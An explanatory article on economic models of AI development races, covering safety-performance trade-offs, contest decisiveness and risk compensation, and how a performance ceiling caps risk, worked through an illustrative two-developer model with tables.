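# Safety and performance in AI races when performance has a ceiling

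## How competition between developers lowers safety

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than their rivals. Most formal work on such races starts from a trade-off between safety and performance. A developer can use a month to test a system or to make it stronger, and it can release a model it understands well or a more capable one it understands less well. More performance usually means more risk of a serious accident, and a developer that fears losing will accept more of that risk than it would without rivals. If performance has a ceiling, a maximum that further risk cannot raise, developers have no reason to take more risk once they reach it, so the position of the ceiling strongly affects how dangerous the race becomes.

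Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models and software for studying AI competition, described a hypothetical safety breakthrough that fails to reduce risk when it announced a web app in August 2022. In this scenario, safety researchers find a way to align many AI systems, though not all, so that they act according to human values with little loss of performance. The researchers share the method with every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The group attributes this to companies using the breakthrough to increase performance. Economists call this risk compensation: people take more risk once something becomes safer, as drivers may when they wear seat belts. Rivalry gives companies a further reason to do it.

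Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model used in the app. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists the app under their names as *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). Their August 2022 working paper, "Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research", does not seem to be publicly available; *Notes on risk compensation*, a later forum essay, still describes some of the group's papers as unpublished. An account of the original model therefore has to rely on the announcement, which explains the mechanism in words and pictures, without equations.

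### The safety-performance curve

The announcement centers on a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Safety is the chance that the system causes no disaster, and performance is how capable and valuable the system is if all goes well. Modeling Cooperation compares the curve to the trade-off between risk and return in the stock market, where an investor who wants a higher expected return must accept a higher chance of loss.

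Plenty of work improves both safety and performance, since a system that reliably does what its developer wants is also a better product. A developer that can still make such improvements is below the curve and should make them, whatever its rivals are doing. The conflict starts once those improvements run out and every further gain in performance reduces safety. The announcement does not include a measurement of how steep the curve is for real AI systems.

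For the curve to produce a race, developers must want something that only one of them can have, such as a dominant market position or a military lead, and their chance of getting it must depend on how their performance compares. Economists use the term "contest function" for a rule that turns performance into chances of winning. A contest's decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It is low when luck mostly decides the winner and high when the best performer nearly always wins.

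Disasters also hurt people who took no part in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the many potential harms to third parties among the reasons companies may do too little about risk, and notes that a private company has less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report treats competition as a separate pressure, because a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first. People often confuse the two when they discuss AI races, but the distinction matters because a remedy for one may do little about the other.

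A competitive equilibrium, which economists usually call a Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The social optimum is the choice that is best when harm to everyone, including outsiders, is counted. Safety is underprovided when it is lower in the competitive equilibrium than at the social optimum.

*Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online tutorial on modelling AI governance, gives an example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it. Two companies, "ShallowMind" and "ClosedAI", can each act safely or take a risk. Taking the risk triples a company's own payoff but adds an independent one-in-two chance that both companies get nothing.

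| ShallowMind's payoff, ClosedAI's payoff | ClosedAI safe | ClosedAI risky |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowMind safe | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| ShallowMind risky | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

ShallowMind earns more by taking the risk, whether ClosedAI avoids it (1.5 against 1) or takes it too (0.75 against 0.5), and the same goes for ClosedAI. Both therefore take the risk and end up with 0.75 each, when they could have had 1. In this example the companies aren't competing for customers or anything else. They do worse only because each ignores the danger it creates for the other.

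### A numerical illustration

The following example includes a contest between developers, which lets us put numbers on both pressures. It is simple enough to solve by hand. The example is illustrative and is not taken from a published paper, and its percentages are not estimates of the danger of any real AI system.

Two developers each choose a level of performance, p₁ and p₂. One of them wins and deploys its system, and the system causes a disaster with probability a·p, where a is a fixed number that says how dangerous the technology is. The safety-performance curve is therefore a straight line. With a = 0.01, a system of performance 10 is 90% safe, one of performance 50 is 50% safe, and at 100 disaster is certain. Developer 1 wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), its share of total performance. The tutorial just mentioned uses the same contest rule, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023),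 in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related contest in which developers divide spending between safety and performance. The winner earns p if no disaster happens. The loser earns nothing, and after a disaster nobody earns anything. Developer 1 can thus expect

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × p₁ × (1 − a·p₁).

Suppose a = 0.01 and both developers start at a performance of 50. Each has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and earns 50 if it does both, so its expected earnings are 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = 12.5. If one developer raises its performance to 60, it wins more often and earns more when it wins, but it is also more likely to have a disaster and earn nothing. The table shows one developer's expected earnings.

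| Own performance | Rival at 50 | Rival at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 60 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

Each developer earns more by moving to 60, whatever its rival does. But when both move, each earns 12.0, down from 12.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%.

Why do they stop at 60? Consider a developer that is tied with its rival and thinks about raising its performance by 1%. The prize grows by 1%. Its chance of winning grows by about half a percent, because it already holds half of total performance and its own increase also enlarges the total. So the gain is 1.5%. Against this, its chance of avoiding disaster shrinks. If r stands for the risk a·p, that chance is 1 − r, and a 1% rise in performance lowers it by r/(1 − r) percent. At low risk the loss is tiny and the developer pushes on; near certain disaster it is enormous. The two balance where

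r/(1 − r) = 1.5, so r = 3/5.

With a = 0.01, this means performance of 60. There is only one such point. As a developer pulls ahead, further performance adds less to its chance of winning and reduces its safety more, so it has a single best reply to whatever its rival does, and the two developers cannot settle at different levels.

The chance of disaster does not depend on *a*. If the technology were half as dangerous, the developers would build systems twice as powerful, and the chance of disaster would still be 60%.

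A developer with no rival gains only the 1% increase in the size of the prize, so it stops at a risk of one half, where r/(1 − r) = 1. This high risk follows from assuming that the developer loses only the prize in a disaster and that the prize keeps growing with performance. *Notes on risk compensation* works through a similar case, in which a single lab weighs the value of a more capable system against the chance of surviving its deployment. The lab often chooses to run some risk there too.

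The same reasoning covers more developers and other degrees of luck. Suppose n developers compete and the chance of winning depends on performance raised to a power k:

p₁ᵏ/(p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ).

The exponent k is the decisiveness of the contest. At k = 0 performance has no effect and everyone has the same chance. At k = 1 the formula is the one above, and as k grows the best performer becomes ever more certain to win. For a developer level with its rivals, 1% more performance now raises the chance of winning by κ percent, where κ = k(n − 1)/n. Adding the 1% growth in the prize gives r/(1 − r) = 1 + κ, and so

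r = (1 + κ)/(2 + κ).

| Number of developers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 70% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Very many | 66.7% | 75% | 85.7% |

When decisiveness (k) is 1, the first rival adds ten percentage points of risk, and all later rivals together add fewer than seven. Even with only two developers, though, risk climbs towards 100% as k grows, because each developer can nearly guarantee that it wins by being slightly ahead, and neither is willing to let the other get ahead.

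Further rivals have a small effect partly because a newcomer in the illustration changes only the odds of winning. In a working paper that UChicago Harris (2026) presented in June, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Splitting that industry into more firms moves resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). When there are few firms, giving them additional resources may improve safety, since they can then pay for safety alongside capability, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The illustration can't produce that effect because its developers have no budgets.

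### How much of the gap is due to competition

So far nobody outside the race has suffered. Suppose now that a disaster also costs outsiders D·p, so that a more powerful system does more damage when it fails. Neither developer pays this cost, and the equilibrium stays where it was. Someone choosing for everybody would count the winner's earnings minus the expected harm,

p(1 − a·p) − a·p × D·p,

and would pick the performance at which this is largest. The answer is a risk of 1/(2(1 + D)). If D = 1, meaning that outsiders lose as much in a disaster as the winner would have earned without one, the social optimum is a risk of 25%, reached at performance 25.

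The gap between a 60% risk and a 25% risk then has two parts. Competition accounts for ten points, since the risk falls from 60% to 50% when there is one developer instead of two. A monopolist would still take the remaining 25 points of risk, because the harm falls on other people. In money terms, the technology's net value to everyone taken together is 12.5 at performance 25, zero at 50 and −12 at 60.

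How much of the gap each cause explains depends on which is removed first. If the two developers still compete but the winner must pay for the harm it does to outsiders, then for D = 1 the winner stands to lose twice as much from each unit of risk, and equilibrium risk falls from 60% to 30%. Removing the rival as well lowers it by only five more points. Competition therefore accounts for five to ten points of the gap, and uncounted harm for the rest. Harm is the larger cause when k = 1, but this could easily reverse. With two developers and k = 5, equilibrium risk is 77.8%, and competition explains nearly 28 points if it is removed first, compared with 25 for harm.

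The value of D is also a guess, and changing it from 1 to 9 lowers the social optimum from 25% to 5%. The calculation leaves out whatever outsiders gain from a successful system, which for useful technology is usually a lot. If they gain as much as the winner does, the optimum for D = 1 rises to a third.

Recent economic papers allow for both causes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy a risky system. They find that competition can make firms deploy too early, even where firms maximising their joint profit would choose the best time for society. This corresponds to the case D = 0 in the illustration, where the lone developer's 50% is the social optimum and competition causes all of the excess. They also describe the opposite failure, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense, and too few of them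 enter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm to others and a contest part, and tries to quantify each. Its stated contribution is the division and the quantities, since the mechanisms are already familiar.

Competition may also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose AI other firms build on. The firms in that market also compete in safety investment, and they invest more than they would if they coordinated, though competition also reduces the profits that pay for it. The result differs from the illustration's because only performance wins in the illustration. If customers can see how safe a product is and care about it, firms also compete on safety, which pushes it up. This seems plausible for a chatbot that gives a bank's customers wrong answers, but much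 less plausible for the kind of harm the race models are about, a disaster that would mostly hit people who never bought the product.

### Decisiveness in the published model

The published model most similar to the 2022 one is in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), two of whom worked on both. In it, two states race for a dangerous military technology. Each state starts with a research capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states. Each state values its own successful deployment at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − η. Enmity, η, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared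 with a shared disaster. At η = 1, a state regards the two as equally bad.

The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance, multiplied by a decisiveness parameter m. Earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that the better performer always wins, which is the limiting case of very large m. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic for new technology. In a forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of using graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor (as a "neutron moderator"). Enrico Fermi was the first to use it, but Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already made the same discovery and failed to apply it.

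They find that greater decisiveness (m) nearly always makes the race more dangerous. When neither state knows even its own capability, or each knows only its own, risk rises with m wherever there is any risk. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher for very large m than for very small m. In simulations of this case, risk climbs steeply at first, then falls slightly once m passes 20.

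When nobody knows anything, the published formula gives a disaster risk of 20% as m becomes very large, using the main simulation's values of μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. As m goes to zero, so does the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the prize at 1, so performance only helps a developer beat its rival, and no one has a reason to cut safety once luck decides the race. In the illustration, a more powerful system is also worth more, so developers still run a 50% risk at k = 0. Which model is closer to AI depends on how much of a developer's reward comes from the system itself and how much from being ahead.

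Enmity, like decisiveness, tends to reduce safety. In all three information cases, states choose lower or equal safety when enmity is higher. The illustration sets enmity at its maximum, because the loser gets nothing, as in a disaster. If the loser instead kept a share 1 − η of the value of its rival's success, κ in the formula would become ηκ. With η at one half, the two developers would settle at a risk of 55.6% instead of 60%.

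What rivals know about each other also affects safety, and the effect depends on decisiveness (m). States that see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are nearly level and cut safety to get ahead. In the main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Lowering m mostly reduces competition between rivals who know they are close, because a small cut in safety no longer gives either much of a lead. It has less effect on a state that can only guess where it stands and suspects that it is behind.

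The authors use the development of the atomic bomb as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. Its spending then rose sharply, reaching 0.4% of national income by 1944, and it went ahead with the Trinity test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The authors read this as a race that became more decisive and therefore more dangerous. The history fits that reading, but the United States also entered the war at the end of 1941, so enmity was rising in the same years, and one case can't separate the two effects. The authors also have to infer decisiveness from how certain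 the scientists sounded, because no one can observe it directly. The case is therefore more useful as an illustration of what decisiveness means in the model than as a test of the model.

### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers, including those who eventually lose, test and deploy systems before anyone has won. If both developers in the illustration deployed, and either one's failure wiped out the earnings of both, each would still choose a risk of 60%, and the chance of at least one disaster would be 84%. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this by letting the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. Each state's safety then partly protects the other, and both choose less of it. In the case without information, at the same parameter values and very high decisiveness, their formula gives a risk of 56%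 when winner and loser count equally and 20% when only the winner counts.

Developers in the illustration also choose only once and never see what the other has done. This probably makes the illustration too pessimistic, at least for some races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances steadily on its own. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and that risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold.

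Whether firms race depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. When the hazard is low, they race, and no threat they could make against each other sustains a permanent joint pause. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate hazard, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Roughly, keeping pace with safety becomes attractive to the pair once the hazard outweighs the extra profit growth from racing. This holds even if the firms don't care about outsiders, and if they did, keeping pace would be easier still. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can build up capability internally before its rival notices can gain a bigger lead by abandoning restraint.

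In the illustration, by contrast, a more dangerous technology leaves the equilibrium risk at exactly 60%. Both results follow from their models' assumptions. A developer that chooses only once can lower its own performance but cannot reward a rival for doing the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who also model states as choosing only once, call this a limitation of their model and suggest an extension in which decisiveness changes during the race. In their forum summary, they warn readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

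The two developers are also identical, unlike real rivals. A developer that must take more risk than the leader to reach the same performance (a laggard) faces different choices. There is also some experimental evidence that being behind changes behaviour by itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

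## What a performance ceiling changes, and why its position matters

In the illustration so far, performance can rise until disaster is certain. Now suppose that performance has a maximum, M, which neither developer can exceed however much risk it accepts. Everything else stays the same, with two equal developers, a = 0.01, D = 1 and a decisiveness of k = 1. Modeling Cooperation calls this maximum the performance boundary and describes it as a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, but in the illustration it is a hard limit.

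### One developer's decision

Suppose M is 40 and the rival has already reached it. The table shows what the other developer can expect to earn at different levels of risk, with and without the ceiling.

| Risk accepted | Expected earnings, no ceiling | Expected earnings, ceiling at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 40% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 14.4 | 8.0 |

The two columns are the same up to a risk of 40%. Each extra point of risk adds a point of performance, which improves the developer's chance of winning and enlarges the prize. Without a ceiling, this continues past 40%, so a developer that accepts a 50% risk gets a system of performance 50 and comes out ahead. With the ceiling, its system has a performance of only 40. Its chance of winning is still even and the prize is the same as at 40% risk, but the system is less likely to work. The developer therefore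 has no reason to accept a risk above 40%.

A performance ceiling therefore also sets a minimum level of safety. With M = 40, performance rises as safety falls from 100% to 60%, then stays flat. A developer below 60% safety could make its system safer without losing any performance, and would do so whatever its rival did. So safety doesn't fall below 1 − a·M, which is 60% here and would be 80% with a ceiling of 20. This minimum depends on the developer knowing roughly where performance stops rising and having something to lose in a disaster.

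At the equilibrium of 60, each developer stopped because the gain from 1% more performance (1.5%) exactly matched the loss in safety. At the ceiling of 40, the gain is still 1.5% but the loss is only 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67%, so the developer would go further if the ceiling allowed it. Economists call a choice like this, at the edge of what is possible, a corner solution. Similarly, someone who wants five concert tickets when the limit is two per customer will buy two, and will still buy two if the price goes up a little.

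For the same reason, small changes in the rival's choice stop mattering when there is a ceiling. Without one, a developer's best choice rises slightly with its rival's, from 58.4 when the rival is at 40 to 61.0 when the rival is at 80. With a ceiling of 40, the best choice is 40 whatever the rival does, even if it drops out, because a developer with no rival would choose 50 if it could. With a higher ceiling of M = 55, the rival still matters a little. If it falls below about 16, the developer is so likely to win that it does better to stay below the ceiling and gain some safety than to increase its chance of winning further.

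In the laboratory races of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done the turn before. A binding ceiling should make developers less likely to respond to a rival by taking more risk, since a developer already at M gains nothing by doing so. We can't tell from the illustration whether real people would show this restraint.

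Mistaken beliefs about danger also matter less at a corner. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, many people who work on AI safety think the big labs are creating more risk than the labs realise. Suppose both developers believe the technology is half as dangerous as it is. Without a ceiling, they would aim for a performance of 120 and expect a 60% risk, but disaster is actually certain at 100 or above. With a ceiling of 40, they build systems of performance 40 whether or not they are mistaken, and the risk is 40%.

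Corner solutions also exist at the safe end. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety can't exceed 1, and when neither state knows its own capability, both choose full safety if the contest is indecisive enough. By their formula, with the values used in the main simulation, this holds up to a decisiveness of about 4.8. Making the race slightly more decisive has no effect until it passes that limit, when risk starts to climb.

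### Three positions for the ceiling

The ceiling's effect on safety depends on where it lies relative to two performance levels from the original illustration: 60, where competing developers stop on their own, and 25, which is best for everyone collectively.

A ceiling above 60 has no effect because the developers never reach it. Risk stays at 60% whether M is 61 or 99. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also has a maximum that doesn't constrain anyone in practice. A state's performance can never exceed its research capability, but it reaches that maximum only by giving up all safety. Winning would then mean certain disaster, so no state that hopes to benefit from winning would go that far.

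A ceiling between 25 and 60 stops developers from going as high as they otherwise would, so lowering it by one point reduces the risk by one percentage point. With a ceiling of M = 40, the risk is 40%, well below the 60% it would be without a ceiling, but safety is still underprovided because someone choosing for everybody would stop at 25.

When the ceiling M is 25 or below, the developers and someone choosing for everybody pick the same point. At M = 20, the risk is 20%. Both society and the developers would accept more risk for more performance, but the ceiling prevents it. The race therefore doesn't reduce safety through the trade-off with performance, though it may do so in other ways, for instance if safety also costs money.

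The next table adds the social value, which is the winner's expected earnings minus the expected harm to outsiders. For D = 1, this is p(1 − 0.02p).

| Ceiling M | Performance both choose | Risk of disaster | Best performance for everyone | Each developer's expected earnings | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 60% | 25 | 12.0 | −12 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40% | 25 | 12.0 | 8 |
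| 25 | 25 | 25% | 25 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 8.0 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 8 |

The best ceiling is 25, the same as the social optimum. Lowering it further still reduces risk, but the lost performance is worth more than the added safety. Ceilings of 40 and 10 both give an expected net benefit of 8. At 40, the developers together expect to gain 24 and outsiders expect to lose 16, compared with a gain of 9 and a loss of 1 at 10. Anyone who thinks harm to bystanders should weigh more than profits would prefer 10 to 40, but giving that harm more weight means choosing a larger D, and 25 would then no longer be the best ceiling.

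More surprisingly, the developers themselves earn the most with a ceiling of 50, and both earn more with any ceiling between 40 and 60 than with none. At exactly 40, they earn what they would with no ceiling, while the expected loss to outsiders falls from 36 to 16. Up to a point, then, a ceiling gives the developers an outcome they would have chosen together but couldn't reach separately. From 40 down to 25, their interests diverge from everyone else's, and each further reduction lowers the developers' earnings.

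A ceiling also changes how much of the remaining excess risk comes from rivalry. With M = 40, the risk the developers choose is 15 percentage points above the best level. Removing one developer, for example by merging the two companies, changes nothing, because the one that remains would still stay at the ceiling. Making the winner liable for the harm it does to outsiders lowers the risk to 30%, and removing the rival after that lowers it by another five points. Competition therefore accounts for between zero and five of the 15 points, depending on which change comes first, and the rest comes from harm to outsiders that the developers don't take into account.

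If outsiders gain as much from a successful system as the winner does, the best ceiling rises to about 33, and the race without a ceiling is worth 12 instead of −12. Any ceiling below about 6.7 is then worse than no ceiling. With the original figures, a low ceiling could never be worse than no ceiling, because even banning the technology is worth zero, which is better than −12. Whether a very low ceiling is better than none therefore depends heavily on how much the technology benefits people who don't build it, which the illustration can't determine.

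### What moves the thresholds

More rivals and a more decisive contest raise the threshold at which developers stop by themselves, while harm to outsiders lowers the threshold that is best for everyone. The results below use a = 0.01.

| Case | Developers stop at | Best for everyone | Ceilings that bind but leave safety underprovided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (two developers, k = 1, D = 1) | 60 | 25 | 25 to 60 |
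| Five developers | 64.3 | 25 | 25 to 64.3 |
| Decisiveness k = 5 | 77.8 | 25 | 25 to 77.8 |
| No harm to outsiders (D = 0) | 60 | 50 | 50 to 60 |
| Great harm to outsiders (D = 9) | 60 | 5 | 5 to 60 |

In the original case, a ceiling of 70 has no effect because performance stays below it. If the contest becomes more decisive, with k = 5, the same ceiling limits performance and holds risk at 70% instead of 77.8%. The more decisive the contest, the more likely a given ceiling is to limit performance and the more risk it prevents.

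Once a ceiling binds, making the race fiercer has no further effect. With M = 40, the risk is 40% for two developers or two hundred, and for every value of k. The results are quite different in models without a ceiling. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab brings its own fixed hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as others join, though the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. A binding ceiling would remove the part of these effects that comes from pushing each developer to higher performance, but not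 the part that comes from having more systems that can fail.

Greater harm from a disaster changes the other threshold. At D = 1, a ceiling of 20 left no safety to be gained and looked stricter than necessary. At D = 9, the same ceiling leaves risk 15 points too high, and its social value falls from 12 to −20, though that is still far better than the −300 of a race without a ceiling. Judging whether a ceiling is low enough therefore requires some idea of how much a disaster would harm people outside the race.

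### Where a ceiling could come from

Limited technical knowledge is the most obvious source of a performance ceiling. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, models such a limit. Each state has a level of knowledge (1, 2 or 3) and can't deploy a version of the technology more capable than that level allows. It can deploy a weaker version, which it understands better, or wait. The paper's example is nuclear warheads, which the United States and the Soviet Union learned to make more powerful over time.

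Whether a technical limit constrains what states deploy can depend on how risky each attempt is. In one of the draft's numerical examples, with fairly low enmity, states always deploy the most capable version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version once they are level, even though the limit still allows the stronger one.

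Technical limits also move. In the draft, each state below the top level has a fixed chance of learning more in every period, after which its ceiling is higher. The illustration shows what this can do. If the ceiling rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, with the danger of the technology at each level of performance unchanged, risk goes from 20% to 40% to 60%, and social value from 12 to 8 to −12. Research that does nothing except make higher performance possible leaves everyone worse off on balance once the ceiling has passed 25. (Real research usually changes the danger as well, which complicates matters.)

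Limited inputs can also hold performance down for a while, but they act as a ceiling only over a period too short for anyone to get more of the input. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity a lab runs, as a fixed total at any moment. A lab divides it between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. A shortage of compute mostly limits speed. The paper assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, and in its calibration a lab that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, reaches the same capability in 22.1 months instead of 18. That delay of about four months has some value, particularly if safety research continues meanwhile.

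Costs can produce a ceiling even where inputs are plentiful. *Notes on risk compensation* argues that more capable or more widely used systems bring in more money but also cost more to build and run, so at any given time there should be some level beyond which a developer would lose money by going further, even if safety were no concern. Modeling Cooperation similarly describes the boundary as a matter of prohibitive cost. Such a ceiling is usually gradual, so a developer near it still gains a little from taking more risk.

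Some buyers gain almost nothing from extra performance. *Notes on risk compensation* uses passenger planes as an example. An airline that flew as fast and as recklessly as it could would offer its passengers only a slightly cheaper ticket and save them the few minutes spent on the safety video. The essay contrasts this with NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving just a little faster often makes a driver much more likely to win.

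The comparison points to a complication, because performance in the illustration buys two separate things: a larger prize and a better chance of winning it. Buyers who are satisfied put a stop to the first. They put a stop to the second only if they also stop choosing between developers on performance. Suppose the prize stops growing at a performance of 25, but the better performer is still more likely to win. A developer level with its rival now gains 0.5% from each extra 1% of performance, instead of 1.5%, and it balances this against the loss of safety where

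r/(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 1/3.

Both developers therefore go past 25, to about 33, and take on extra risk for performance that no buyer values. The problem is much worse when the contest is more decisive. At k = 5, the gain is 2.5% and risk settles at 71.4%, not far below the 77.8% it would reach if the prize kept growing. So a market in which customers have all the quality they need may not be at the kind of ceiling that matters here. A military contest, or a market where the top-ranked product takes nearly all the sales, could stay dangerous long after extra performance stopped being useful.

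Finally, a law or an agreement can set a ceiling. If everyone complies, the arithmetic is the same as for a technical limit. But developers can evade a rule, unlike a physical limit, and those who would rather be at 60 have a reason to evade one set at 40.

### Why a ceiling is not the same as caution

A binding ceiling stops developers from increasing their risk even if they have not become careful. Suppose the ceiling is 20, and compare the two developers of the illustration with two others who pay in full for any harm they do to outsiders. Both pairs build systems of performance 20 and run a 20% risk, so an observer could not tell the pairs apart. If the ceiling then rises to 80, the pair that pays for harm goes to 30 and the other pair goes to 60.

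A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* uses "meaningful restraint" to describe people holding back a lot from what they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. Developers at a binding ceiling show no meaningful restraint in this sense. Modeling Cooperation associates the performance boundary with companies that are not safety-conscious, since they are the most likely to push all the way up to it. The ceiling limits the risk from these companies only as long as it limits what they are able to do.

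The risk can still be high when developers reach the ceiling. If the contest in the illustration is extremely decisive, with k = 20, two developers without a ceiling would stop at a risk of about 92%. A ceiling at 90 would stop them sooner, but the chance of disaster would still be 90%. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the chance of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys, so a state takes the highest risk available to it when it deploys the most capable version it can build. In their numerical examples, a version one step below the limit carries a 5% risk per attempt, while the version at the limit can carry a risk of up to 50%. The exception is a state at the top level of knowledge, which has mastered the technology and can deploy even the most capable version without risking disaster.

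Speed limits can be just as unhelpful. When the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race, both run at maximum speed in every situation, so they are always at a ceiling and also as reckless as the model allows. Setting the maximum only slightly above the pace of safety research doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Racing can remain an equilibrium even then, if the hazard grows in proportion to how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

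## When safety improvements reduce risk and when competition cancels them

A safety improvement is new knowledge that lowers a system's risk at a given performance. In the illustration, it lowers a, which has been fixed until now. Suppose researchers halve a from 0.01 to 0.005 and share the method with both developers. The risk of disaster from a system of performance 40 then falls from 40% to 20%. The developers can keep the lower risk, or build stronger systems and run as much risk as before.

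| Ceiling M | Performance before | Performance after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 60% | 40% |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 10% |

The first row repeats the original illustration. With a ceiling of 40 or 20, the developers were already at the ceiling, so they can't turn the improvement into performance and the risk halves. With a ceiling of 80, they use part of the improvement to raise performance from 60 to 80, and only the rest reduces the risk.

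It helps to follow the ceiling of 80 in smaller steps. As before, the social value assumes D = 1.

| Danger a | Performance | Risk | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 60% | −12 |
| 0.009 | 66.7 | 60% | −13.3 |
| 0.0075 | 80 | 60% | −16 |
| 0.00625 | 80 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 80 | 40% | 16 |
| 0.0025 | 80 | 20% | 48 |

The risk does not change until a falls to 0.0075, where a 60% risk gives a performance of exactly 80. Below that, each 1% cut in a lowers the risk by 1%. Modeling Cooperation found the same pattern in its web app, where total safety rises only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the performance boundary. Anyone who judged a research programme by its first results here would call it useless, even though the next step of the same size cuts the risk by 20 points.

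Social value falls before it rises. At a = 0.0075 the chance of disaster is still 60%, but the system is more powerful and does more damage when it fails. The developers together expect to earn 32 instead of 24, while outsiders expect to lose 48 instead of 36. The fall depends on the assumption that damage grows with performance. If a disaster did the same damage however powerful the system was, the expected harm would stay constant while the winner's earnings grew, so the improvement would raise social value even at an unchanged risk.

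Risk can also stay the same when nothing has gone wrong. With no ceiling, someone choosing for everybody would also respond to a halving of a by doubling performance, from 25 to 50. This would keep the risk at 25% and double the social value to 25. A developer with no rival would go from 50 to 100 and keep its risk at 50%. The complete offset therefore comes from the shape of the safety-performance curve, since halving a gives everyone twice the performance at each level of risk. Competition determines how high the risk is to begin with. Modeling Cooperation says in a footnote that worrying risk compensation can occur without competition, though competition often makes it worse.

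### Why careless developers gain more

Modeling Cooperation concludes, counterintuitively, that safety improvements may be most useful when AI companies are not safety-conscious. Companies that already take some care stay well below the boundary, and a small improvement may only encourage them to be more reckless. The illustration leads to the same conclusion. In the next table, the ceiling stays at 80 and the companies in the race vary.

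| Developers | Risk at a = 0.01 | Value of a at which they reach the ceiling | Risk at a = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who pay for harm to outsiders | 30% | 0.00375 | 30% |
| One alone | 50% | 0.00625 | 40% |
| Two, k = 1 | 60% | 0.0075 | 40% |
| Two, k = 5 | 77.8% | 0.0097 | 40% |

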